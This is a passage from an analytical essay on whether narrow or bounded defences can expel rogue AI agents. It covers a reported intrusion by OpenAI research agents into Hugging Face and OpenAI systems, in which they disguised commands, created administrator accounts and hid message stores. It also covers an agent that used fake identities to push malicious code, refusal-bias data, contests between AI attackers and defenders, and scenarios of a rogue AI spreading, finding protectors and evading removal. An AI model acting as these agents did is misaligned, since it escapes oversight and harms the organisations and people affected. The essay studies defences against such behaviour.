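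An agent may also tamper with the records reviewers read. METR found that agents had disguised some commands as other commands in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors rely on. Monitors need a record that the agent cannot edit.

### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face's responders had to find out what the intruders had accessed and which keys they had stolen. The log held more than 17,000 actions, far too many to read by hand. The responders tried leading commercial models (Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*), but the requests failed.

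The analysis involved sending the models many real attack commands. The commercial providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The attackers weren't restricted in this way because OpenAI had switched off the relevant filters for its test.

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. This also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. It advises other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. However, a small clinic may not be able to afford the hardware.

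The model may have been most useful for finding stolen keys. The agents had scrambled much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the responders eventually recovered by decoding that traffic. Without the decoding, the other three-quarters would have stayed valid until Hugging Face's broader replacement of passwords reached them. The company also closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, and tightened the rules on what could run there.

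GLM-5.2 is a general model, but here it had a bounded job. It read and explained logs, while people decided what to disconnect and rebuild. The defence therefore meets only the looser version of the narrow-AI test.

### What actually stopped the attack?

Detectors showed people where to look. People then cut the network access, and the last recorded action came just before or during the shutdown that followed. A general model helped them remove what was left, but no free-roaming defensive agent took part. On this evidence, a bounded defence can expel hundreds of capable agents from a large company's network.

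But the agents' activity had roughly halved before the network cut, from 7,677 actions on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July, by Hugging Face's count. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and it doesn't know why. A time limit or a technical fault at OpenAI may have helped end the attack.

The agents also had a limited goal, which was to get information about a test. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the answers, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with such tests. One of the company's investigators told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

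The agents could have done much more damage. At one point they could change some of Hugging Face's private source code, and one agent proposed a change, but it never reached the company's products. An agent that wanted to survive could have spent those 39 hours hiding ways back in or tampering with software that other organisations download. The agents' limited aim probably did more than any defensive tool to keep the damage small, while cutting network access did the most to end the intrusion.

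Hugging Face had also contained the agents only within its own network. The model was still running on OpenAI's computers, and on 19 July agents there broke further into OpenAI's systems. Agents from a different research model found a master key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves new administrator passes, so cancelling their existing accounts would not have kept them out.

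OpenAI had to do a lot of work to cut the agents off fully, even though it owned the machines. On 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, closed 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and blocked outgoing connections. By 23 July they reported that every job using the research model's family had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version, which had been receiving little traffic. The search took nine days inside a single company that wanted to find every copy and had the legal right to do so. An AI already spread across many countries would be far harder to shut down.

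The incident is therefore good evidence that ordinary defences can expel a general agent when somebody acts on their warnings, but only weak evidence about whether they could expel one that is trying to stay.

### A maintainer who refused

A second case from the same month involved deceiving a person. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 122 runs of its cyber tests. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

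In the most serious case, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to solve its task by getting malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. The Institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes on his blog, reports no known harm and does not settle how far the model realised it was dealing with real people.

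The maintainer had no special tool and only had to judge the code, without working out that an AI was behind the accounts. This kind of defence is useful because it doesn't depend on how clever or human the attacker seems. The agent also had to wait for approval, so its speed didn't help.

The same check could easily fail elsewhere. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports warnings from security specialists about approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. If each project has one reviewer with a 5 per cent chance of being fooled, an agent that tries 50 projects has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Requiring approval from two reviewers who judge independently would cut the chance of fooling both to 0.25 per cent per project, and the agent's chance of succeeding at least once to about 12 per cent.

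Requiring two approvals helps only if the second reviewer isn't another identity the agent invented. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers who have never met, so many projects would need a better way to check who their reviewers are.

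## How much does a defender lose by being bounded?

Limits can weaken a defender in four ways. It may have to wait for a person's approval, refuse a task the defence needs, lack permission to change the right machine, or face an attack outside its assigned job. Contests between AI agents give rough estimates of some of these losses. In these contests, defenders with few limits also caused damage themselves.

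### Patching without breaking the service

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one agent attacking the other team's computer and another protecting its own. Every agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

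| Outcome | Successes in 46 attempts | p-value against gaining access |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 13 (28.3%) | |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 (54.3%) | 0.019 |
| Defender also kept every service running | 11 (23.9%) | 0.81 |
| Defender also kept every intruder out | 7 (15.2%) | 0.21 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two true rates were equal. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the defenders' lead in patching, but the lead disappears once they also have to keep services running. The two sides may still differ at defence with full service, because with so few matches the results are consistent with anything from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers.

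The two jobs also differed in difficulty, because a defender started with full control of its computer while an attacker had only an address. The strictest standard understates how well defenders kept intruders out, since attackers failed to enter 33 of the 46 computers. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software around the model.

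Of the 25 defenders that patched a flaw, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. Defenders often changed things that weren't vulnerable, such as the settings for remote login. An agent with permission to change only the vulnerable program couldn't have made that mistake, so a well-chosen limit might have improved the defence.

The lead in patching doesn't hold for newer models in general. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave seven agent systems attack and repair tasks in five software environments whose flaws weren't public. Repair scored higher in two environments and attack in three. On 209 published flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair, 175 to 161, but chance could explain that gap. Stopping one exploit often wasn't enough, because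 in 92 of 524 rounds of testing another one still worked. (Some of those rounds tested unfinished repairs.)

### How much access does a defender need?

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, measured the effect of access more directly. They set an attacker running on Claude Opus 4.6 loose on two test networks and counted how many "flags", or hidden markers, it collected in an hour. The defenders in this table used the same model:

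| Defence | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines | Model fees for defending 30 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 | |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 | About $2 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $63 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $1.31 |

A defending agent confined to one machine achieved little because the attacker could go around it. On the smaller network, for example, a neighboring web server had the same flaw. But 30 agents, each confined to its own machine and working independently, denied the attacker as many flags as one agent that controlled every machine. The defense therefore had to cover the whole network, but could do so without giving any single agent control over all of it. Using 30 agents cost 48 times as much in model fees, though this was still only $63.

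The zeros for the larger network are misleading because defenders got them by blocking incoming connections on every machine, which made all the servers unreachable. Balassone and colleagues would have counted that as a failure, as would a hospital that relies on its servers. The results also come from few runs and from the same company's software, so they are better evidence that partial coverage fails than that full coverage works.

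### How long can a defender wait?

None of these contests made a defender wait for a person to approve its response. On the two small networks, however, attacks took between 22 and 30 minutes when there was no defender, so an approval that took 30 minutes would have come too late.

The same attacker took 4 hours 11 minutes to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines with no defender. A 30-minute wait for approval is about an eighth of that time, and about 4 per cent of the 13 hours that OpenAI's agents took to gain wide access at Hugging Face, so a defender has time for one approval at either pace.

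A defence may need many approvals, though. In another exercise, a simulation of a healthcare provider and a government agency, the defending agent took 17 actions in response to the attack. Approving them one at a time, at 30 minutes each, would take eight and a half hours. The agent detected the attacker after 32 minutes and had blocked it after 48. But four of its seven phases of work came before the attack, when a person could have approved the whole plan at once.

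The attacker took none of the 15 machines in that exercise, but this was only partly because of the agent. A smaller model, alias2-mini, put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker still made no progress, mostly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts.

### When the model refuses

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that student teams made to language models while defending live systems in an American competition. The models refused 12.2 per cent of them, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests for help hardening a system and 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs.

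If refusals were independent, an agent that had to analyse malware and then harden the system would get help with both only 37 per cent of the time (0.657 × 0.562). A student who is refused can reword the question, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might fail silently and report the job as done. Requests that said the work was authorised were refused more often (21.8 per cent) than those that didn't (11.6 per cent), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

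These rates are out of date because the models are from 2024, but the problem remained in July 2026, when hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigators. Refusals also do little to make the defender itself safer, because providers build them in to hinder criminals.

A defender can run its own model, as Hugging Face did, but this may mean using a weaker one. On the two small test networks, alias2-mini, which is designed to run on an organisation's own hardware, protected as many flags as Opus 4.6. On the simulated company network, it didn't change any administrators' passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out by disabling password logins without setting up another way in. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as it took with no defender. The instructions were written for Opus, which put the smaller model at a disadvantage.

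### Attackers that the training left out

Some narrow defenders learn by trial and error. Researchers often train and compare them in the CAGE challenges, which *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes as simulated scenarios for developing autonomous defenders. In the fourth challenge, a team of agents protects a company network from a scripted attacker. The team loses points when simulated staff can't work, services are unreachable, or the attacker completes a damaging action.

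*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scripted attacker with one that learns. A small language model reads a summary of earlier attacks and plans a new strategy, and a second model turns the plan into a program. The first model learns from how well the program does. This attacker made the scores of four trained defenders 628 per cent worse on average. In another simulator, it cut the defender's reward by 99 per cent and learned to give up on machines that looked like decoys. Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each defender, much as a rogue AI might practise on a stolen copy of the defender.

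An attacker can cause losses like these without learning. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) kept the standard attacker's list of actions but changed how often it chose each one. The modified attacker took full control of a machine faster and spent more of its time doing damage there. Two leading defenders' scores fell, KEEP's from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843. The learning attacker had lowered H-MARL Expert's score only slightly further, to −850.

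Part of this fall would happen to any defender, including a general agent, because the new attacker does more damage with each machine it controls. To isolate the loss from narrowness, researchers would have to compare these defenders with others trained against the new attacker. A score six times worse also doesn't mean six times as many break-ins, because the score includes a one-point penalty for each order to restore a machine. That penalty made up about 41 per cent of KEEP's ordinary loss.

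Defenders can be trained against more kinds of attacker. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a controller choosing among specialised defenders did better than any of them alone and could handle several attackers. This fits Drexler's picture of many services working together. The controller could still perform poorly against an attacker unlike all of those in training.

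Badly timed orders may cause some of the performance loss that seems to come from human supervision. In the CAGE simulator, an order that arrives while an agent is busy disappears without an error message. Rice and colleagues tested a scripted supervisor and found that holding its orders until the agents were free improved the two defenders' scores by 25 and 28 points, and by 173 and 316 points against the more destructive attacker.

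### When the intruder uses the defence

A general model with wide access doesn't necessarily foresee more than a bounded one. On the simulated company network, a defender running on Opus 4.6 had a map, administrator passwords for every machine and a 30-minute head start. It changed the passwords of all user accounts but left the factory password on the system that monitored the network.

The attacker logged in to the monitoring system and searched its records, which included the defender's commands and, in them, a new administrator password in plain text. The attacker used that password to copy the credentials of every account, then spread further through another of the defender's tools, which runs commands on remote machines. The password from the defender's commands let the attacker win, although the defence had tripled the time the attacker needed, to just over 12 hours, and cut the number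 of machines compromised from 11 to 6.

The attacker didn't hijack the defending agent, but it had reason to try. A defensive agent's passwords, knowledge of the network and power to run commands are just as useful to whoever takes it over. During development, attackers that found a route blocked began to target the defender's machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to tell them not to, and a rogue AI would have no such instruction.

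Suppose an intruding AI has a 2 per cent chance of hijacking any one agent. If a single agent controls 30 machines, the defender has a 2 per cent chance of losing them all. If each machine has its own agent, the intruder has a 45 per cent chance of hijacking at least one, but each success gives it only one machine. The average loss is 0.6 machines in both cases. Splitting the job therefore makes the intruder less likely to take over the whole network but more likely to gain a foothold. If all 30 agents run the same model, the text that fools one may also fool the rest, in which case most of the benefit disappears.

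Most organisations should therefore use limited tools, such as one that reads logs but cannot change anything. A clinic without security staff is unlikely to notice that someone has misconfigured its general defensive agent or taken it over. An intelligence agency might reasonably accept the risk, because it faces stronger attackers and can pay people to watch the agent.

### Designs in between

Engineers can recover part of what the limits cost without giving an agent free rein:

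| Design | Loss it reduces | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Actions approved in advance | Waiting for a person | No answer to attacks nobody foresaw |
| Short-lived permissions | Lack of access to the affected machine | A delay, if a person has to grant them |
| General reasoning with a fixed list of actions | Failure to understand an unfamiliar attack | No way to take an action missing from the list |

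Security teams already approve some actions in advance. Rice and colleagues note that these teams use playbooks, automatic rules that isolate or rebuild a machine when a known sign of attack appears. A playbook could respond before a 22-minute attack ends, but an intruder who can fake the sign could use the playbook to shut down healthy machines. An hourly cap on how many machines it can isolate would limit the damage.

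An agent with short-lived permissions might normally only be able to read logs, but get control of a machine for 20 minutes after an alert about that machine. If there is one alert a day, the agent has that control about 1.4 per cent of the time. An intruder who has hijacked the agent can wait for an alert or cause one, so the protection is weaker than it looks.

The design with a fixed list lets a general model interpret the evidence but restricts how it can respond. *COHORT* (2026) mentions an example, Agent-NIRS, which uses a language model to write firewall rules in response to intrusion alerts. Such a system may recognise an attack that no playbook describes. But firewall rules alone made 30 servers unreachable. A sensible safeguard is to have each rule expire after a few minutes unless a separate check confirms that the services still work.

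None of these designs stops a model from refusing. To prevent refusals, a defender needs its own model or access to a provider's programme for approved users, such as the one through which Heldt and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol.

The designs work well together, but a defender would still have to ask a person before taking any action that isn't on the list. On the simulated company network, one such action might have been changing the monitoring system's password. The attack took 12 hours, so the agent had plenty of time to ask, but it never noticed that the password needed changing.

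## Could specialised tools remove an AI that has already spread?

The owner of a network can search it, change its passwords and rebuild its machines. An AI that has spread across the internet runs on computers belonging to thousands of owners in many countries, most of whom don't know it is there. To remove it, somebody has to reach those computers, recognise the AI on each one, and delete it faster than it makes new copies.

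Vermeer considers two specialised tools that would spread through networks to remove a misaligned AI. He calls them highly speculative, but thinks they are more likely to work than his other two options, which are shutting down the internet and detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Shutting down the internet would require control of network operators around the world, would cripple services that people depend on, and might not stop an AI that could find other routes. Covering a tenth of the world's land with electromagnetic pulses could take about 150 nuclear detonations. The pulses might not harm computers inside buildings, and the detonations could start a nuclear war.

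### Starving the AI of computing power

"Digital vermin" would compete with the rogue AI for computers. They would be programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up processing time on useless calculations. Vermeer compares them to cryptojacking malware, which secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. He lists three requirements:

- enough hacking skill to enter new systems, stay there and run programs
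- the ability to change themselves so that they can colonise new kinds of machine and compete with the AI
- ideally, a kill switch that lets people stop them after the crisis.

He thinks the first requirement can be met, because nobody would consider releasing vermin unless an AI with those skills already existed. But the vermin would also need a way into machines the AI controls, and the AI might have fixed the flaws it used to get in. He is less sure about the second requirement, since a capable AI might learn to delete the vermin faster than they adapt.

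He treats the kill switch as optional, partly because the AI might find it and use it. An outsider did this in 2017, when a security researcher largely stopped the WannaCry worm by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran.

The great advantage of vermin is that they don't have to recognise the AI. Sixteen AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each have 1,280 gigabytes in total. If vermin fill 480 of these, only 800 are left, so a model that needs 810 can't load, however well it is disguised. A hospital's model of the same size can't load either. An AI with administrator control of the machine could delete the vermin, but the hospital might not know how. The vermin could therefore do more harm to bystanders than to their target.

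Vermin without a kill switch would also be outside human control as soon as someone released them. They would be narrow, since they do only one thing, but would have almost no limits.

### Can a hunter be both effective and controlled?

A hunter/killer AI would find and delete the rogue AI, and would need the same hacking skills to do it. It would also have to defeat an adaptive opponent with a lot of computing power while staying under human control or sharing human aims. Vermeer doubts that it could do both, because a hunter with less independence than the rogue AI might lose, and guardrails that keep the hunter under control might also make it less effective.

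He counters that the hunter could have far more computing power. The rogue AI would have to break into one machine after another and get past each owner's defences, while the hunter could legally use whole data centres. He thinks this advantage might outweigh the limits on the hunter, provided that more computing power does make an AI more capable.

With extra computing power, such as a data centre full of AI chips, defenders could examine captured copies of the rogue AI, look for flaws in the machines it controls and test ways of deleting it. But the extra power wouldn't give their removal tool permission to enter a bank's network, or let it run a large model on a slow office computer.

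This suggests a design that Vermeer doesn't discuss. The general model could stay in the data centre, where people can switch it off, and write small removal programs that each delete one version of the rogue AI and expire after a few hours. People could test these programs before sending them out. The model would then be a bounded system that produces narrow ones, and an intruder would gain much less by capturing a removal program than by hijacking the model. But a small program couldn't respond to anything unexpected without contacting the data centre, and the rogue AI might block the connection.

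Vermeer proposes using his options in layers, for example sending in the hunter first and then shutting down the internet to stop any surviving copies from coordinating. The shutdown would also cut the hunter off from its data centres, so defenders would then lose their main advantage.

### The worm that removed a worm

Somebody has already released a self-spreading repair program. In July 2003, Microsoft published a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. The Blaster worm began using the flaw on 11 August and infected more than 100,000 computers within a week. On 18 August another worm, known as Welchia or Nachi, appeared. Bekker (2003) reported in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* that Welchia entered through the same flaw, tried to download Microsoft's patch, and removed any copy of Blaster it found. Welchia also used an older flaw to enter some web servers.

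Welchia, the worm meant to remove Blaster, caused a good deal of damage itself. A security specialist quoted in Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* said that it flooded networks with traffic as it searched for new machines. This made important servers unreachable and kept administrators from cleaning up Blaster. Welchia could cripple a large company's network even if the company had patched the flaw that Blaster exploited.

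According to Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* (2003), Welchia also installed the patch improperly, which could leave the computer vulnerable and interfere with a later attempt to install the patch correctly.

Welchia did have one useful feature, an expiry date. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 per cent of the infected machines by the end of 2003. On the rest, the worm seems to have deleted itself when the machines restarted after 1 January 2004, and network traffic returned to normal. This is one network operator's estimate, but it suggests that the expiry date removed more copies than people did.

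Blaster had no such date and was still spreading a year later. During the outbreak, a system monitoring about one 256th of all internet addresses detected nearly 15,000 infected machines in the busiest hour. In August and September 2004 it still detected up to 500 an hour. Microsoft had released a removal tool that January and reported that it cleaned 8 million computers, yet the measured activity hardly changed. People who didn't know their computers were infected probably didn't download the tool.

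A government could do better than Welchia's author by testing the repair and limiting the traffic. It would still be changing computers without their owners' consent, and any mistake in the repair would spread as fast as the repair itself.

### Removal by court order

Police have since removed malware without releasing a worm, by taking over the servers criminals used to control it. Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers when police from several countries seized its servers in January 2021. Infected machines regularly checked those servers for updates, so the police supplied an update that cut the machines off from the criminals and deleted Emotet that April.

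PlugX, a spying program that American prosecutors attribute to hackers working for China, had a built-in command to delete itself. Researchers at the French company Sekoia took over an abandoned address that one version still contacted for commands. The FBI then obtained court warrants and used the self-delete command to remove PlugX from about 4,200 American computers by January 2025. The warrants didn't cover computers abroad, and the command couldn't reach copies on USB sticks or on machines that never went online.

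| Case | What removal relied on | What an adaptive AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Blaster, removed by Welchia | A known file name and a flaw that was still open | Change its files and close the flaw behind it |
| Welchia | An expiry date in the program | Delete the date |
| Emotet | Servers whose updates every copy accepted | Use no central server, or accept only updates signed with a secret key |
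| PlugX | A built-in delete command and an abandoned address | Remove the command and watch its addresses |

All four programs kept doing what they were written to do, but the people behind a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, can adapt and often rebuild it. Microsoft and its partners disabled most of the servers behind the TrickBot botnet in October 2020, but the botnet's operators set up new ones. In November 2021 TrickBot began installing Emotet again, ten months after police seized Emotet's servers. PlugX was easier to remove because nobody was using that address any more.

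A rogue AI would resemble TrickBot's operators more than the software they ran, because it could notice that its copies were disappearing, work out how they were being removed, and change the remaining ones. A removal script might therefore work well for only the first hour, so defenders would do better to prepare several scripts and use them on many machines at once.

Some methods of removal don't depend on how the AI behaves. Microsoft advised owners of compromised computers to erase everything and reinstall the software from a clean copy, which also removes undiscovered back doors. Reinstalling is a very narrow task, and it works as well on an AI as on a worm unless the intruder has altered the hardware's built-in software. But the owner has to know that the machine is infected and be willing to do without it for a while.

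### How fast does removal have to be?

Suppose that the number of copies doubles every 6 hours if nobody interferes. Each copy then makes an average of ln 2 / 6, or about 0.116, new copies an hour, which is one every 8.7 hours. If defenders remove the average copy in less than 8.7 hours, it doesn't last long enough to replace itself, and the population shrinks. If T is the average time to remove a copy, in hours, then after t hours

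copies = starting copies × e^((0.116 − 1/T) × t)

If there are 1,000 copies at the start and defenders take an average of 1 hour to remove each one, they can expect fewer than one to remain after about 8 hours. If waiting for approvals raises the average to 12 hours, there will be about 2,200 copies after a day and 223,000 after a week, provided the AI can find enough machines.

The 12-hour wait does so much damage because it applies to every copy. Suppose instead that officials take 12 hours to approve the whole campaign, and removal then takes 1 hour per copy. The population grows to 4,000 while they decide, but the tools remove every copy in another nine and a half hours. People can therefore decide whether to start the campaign and still leave the tools enough time to succeed, as long as they don't have to approve each deletion.

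Patching also gives defenders more time. If the AI picks its targets at random and defenders have patched 30 per cent of them, each copy makes 30 per cent fewer new copies. The limit rises from 8.7 hours to 12.4, so even the slow removal works, though only just.

Some machines will be out of reach, because they are in an uncooperative country or because nobody knows they are infected. Suppose 50 copies run on such machines and keep trying to spread to others:

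| Average time to remove a copy that defenders can reach | Copies after 24 hours, from 1,000, if defenders can reach all of them | Lasting number of reachable copies, with 50 more out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 7 |
| 6 hours | 293 | 113 |
| 8 hours | 797 | 610 |
| 12 hours | 2,165 | Keeps growing |

Fast removal no longer eradicates the AI. Even if defenders remove every copy they can reach within an hour, they have to remove about 157 new copies a day for as long as the 50 out-of-reach copies keep running. If 5 per cent of new copies land on other machines that defenders can't reach, the total doubles about every four and a half days, even though defenders remove the rest within an hour.

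The 6-hour figure is only an illustration. Blaster's numbers doubled about every nine minutes at first, which would have given defenders a limit of 13 minutes. But Blaster could run on almost any unpatched Windows computer, while a large model needs a group of expensive chips. If its numbers double every three days, the limit is more than four days.

The removal time also includes the time to find a copy, which is usually the longest part. A faster deletion tool would do little to shorten removal unless defenders can also find copies much faster than the 14-day median in Mandiant's cases, for example by using decoys or checking who is renting AI chips.

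### Who is the attacker?

Defenders may also lose time working out what they are fighting. RAND ran its exercise about rogue AI agents four times in 2025, with current and former officials among the participants. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible.

The response participants wanted depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they would have treated the attack as an act of war and mobilised to prevent a move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. These responses are incompatible because it would be very hard to prepare for war with China while asking for its help.

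The participants did not learn that AI agents were responsible until the second half of the exercise, which was set a week later. A week allows 28 doublings at one every 6 hours, so the AI would have run out of suitable machines long before then. An AI might also delay this discovery by imitating the language, working hours and tools of a known group of hackers.

A hunter/killer AI would add to the confusion because it would break into computers around the world, including Chinese ones, and from the outside this would look like an American cyberattack. Vermeer chose options that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice, but in his conclusions he favours plans that countries have agreed on before a crisis. For example, officials could arrange in advance how to tell other governments which removal programs were theirs.

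Participants also listed measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as hardening critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These can begin in the first hour, and none requires a general agent. But the exercise shows only what officials would want, not whether it would work. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if an AI had spread as far as the one in the scenario.

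### Held down or out of reach

If defenders can't eradicate the AI, it might persist at a low level, as botnets and online drug markets do. Cloud companies would keep closing its accounts, owners would keep reinstalling their operating systems, and police would occasionally seize servers. The AI would take over neglected computers but never control enough of them to do much more. This outcome matches the 1-hour row of the table, where defenders hold the number down with steady effort. Containment would have succeeded, and narrow tools could do most of the daily work.

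The population of rogue AIs might die out, because they have to pay for or steal all their computing power, and early ones may not manage this for long. Their goals could also drift as they change themselves, which could make them more or less dangerous.

The worse outcome is that the AI escapes the pressure, perhaps by improving itself. Training a leading AI from scratch takes resources that only the largest AI companies have, so a rogue AI probably couldn't do it. But if researchers find a way for AI systems to keep learning from experience without much compute, it might become better at breaking in, use the stolen machines to learn more, and repeat the process. In the model, this shortens the doubling time. If copies double every 3 hours instead of 6, defenders have to remove them in an average of 4.3 hours. AI companies could use the same methods with far more chips, but unlike the rogue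 AI, they would have to test their defensive systems before releasing them.

The other way would be to find a protector, which would give the AI machines that defenders can't reach. In Myanmar, armed groups shelter online scam centres in return for a share of the money, and an AI might offer corrupt officials or a militia a similar deal. A government under heavy sanctions, such as North Korea's, might protect a data centre running the AI from foreign police in exchange for help with hacking.

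This is much more speculative than persistence at a low level. The AI would need to be very good at negotiating, and it would probably have to pose as a human group, because few governments would knowingly trust it. It would also have to resist its protector's attempts to copy or take control of it. Powerful states might try to do the same. If one of them would rather capture the AI than delete it, the cooperation needed for removal would be much harder to get.

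## Can specialised defences meet attacks outside computer networks?

An AI that can't break into a company's network might instead try to deceive its finance staff by phone. It might also order genetic material, hire people, or take over machines that can hurt someone. Patches and firewalls do little to stop these attacks, so each kind needs its own defence.

### Persuasion and fraud

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared frontier models with skilled human persuaders. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table compares the change with that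 of people who had chatted about something unrelated:

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

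The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

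Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months it had no detectable effect on a new donation. This fading is somewhat reassuring if a rogue AI wants to change public opinion, but the AI may only need to persuade a clerk to do one thing once. However, giving away a few pence is easy and harmless, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often an AI could persuade a laboratory technician to break a rule.

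Slowing the AI down wouldn't be enough, because the slowed version still matched coached elite debaters. A better defence is a procedure that works however convincing the request is. One example is an out-of-band identity check, in which the recipient confirms a request through a separate channel that the requester didn't choose. If an email from the finance director asks for a payment, the clerk phones the director on the number in the company's own records. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. A call to the real finance director would probably have prevented this. A more lifelike fake doesn't help the AI unless the AI also controls the director's phone.

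The check confirms who made a request, but not whether the request is sensible. If the AI has persuaded the real director that a payment is urgent, she will confirm it. Requiring a second person's approval helps if that person looks at the evidence before talking to the director. Otherwise the director, a sincere and trusted colleague, will make the AI's case for it. The persuaders in the experiments were strangers, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective.

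Many companies already use both procedures for large payments, but they often allow exceptions in emergencies, which gives an AI a reason to invent an emergency. Neither procedure protects voters from large numbers of bad arguments. However, an AI would have to keep reaching the same people with these arguments as their effect faded, and online platforms can make that harder by verifying accounts.

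### Screening DNA orders

A rogue AI that wanted to start an epidemic would need a laboratory and someone to work in it, though automation is reducing the need for workers. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures. People still had to keep the laboratory running, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

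The AI would probably also need made-to-order DNA. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that suppliers compare the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fill, delay or refuse the order. Screening is a very narrow task, and it works the same way whether the customer is an AI, a terrorist or a careless student. It can also be cheap, since AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists several free screening tools.

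*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces DNA screening to software that private groups developed in the mid-2000s for suppliers to use voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the American government issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job that an approved screening tool hasn't authorised. A single researcher's violation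 can count against the whole institution.

The policy leaves large gaps:

- Privately funded buyers aren't covered. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to them.
- It applies only in the United States, while China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep access to the American market.
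- Older benchtop machines remain in use, and biologists can alter DNA without ordering it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raises both problems in 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of Science magazine's reporting.
- The agency that must test the screening tools has no guaranteed funding for the work.

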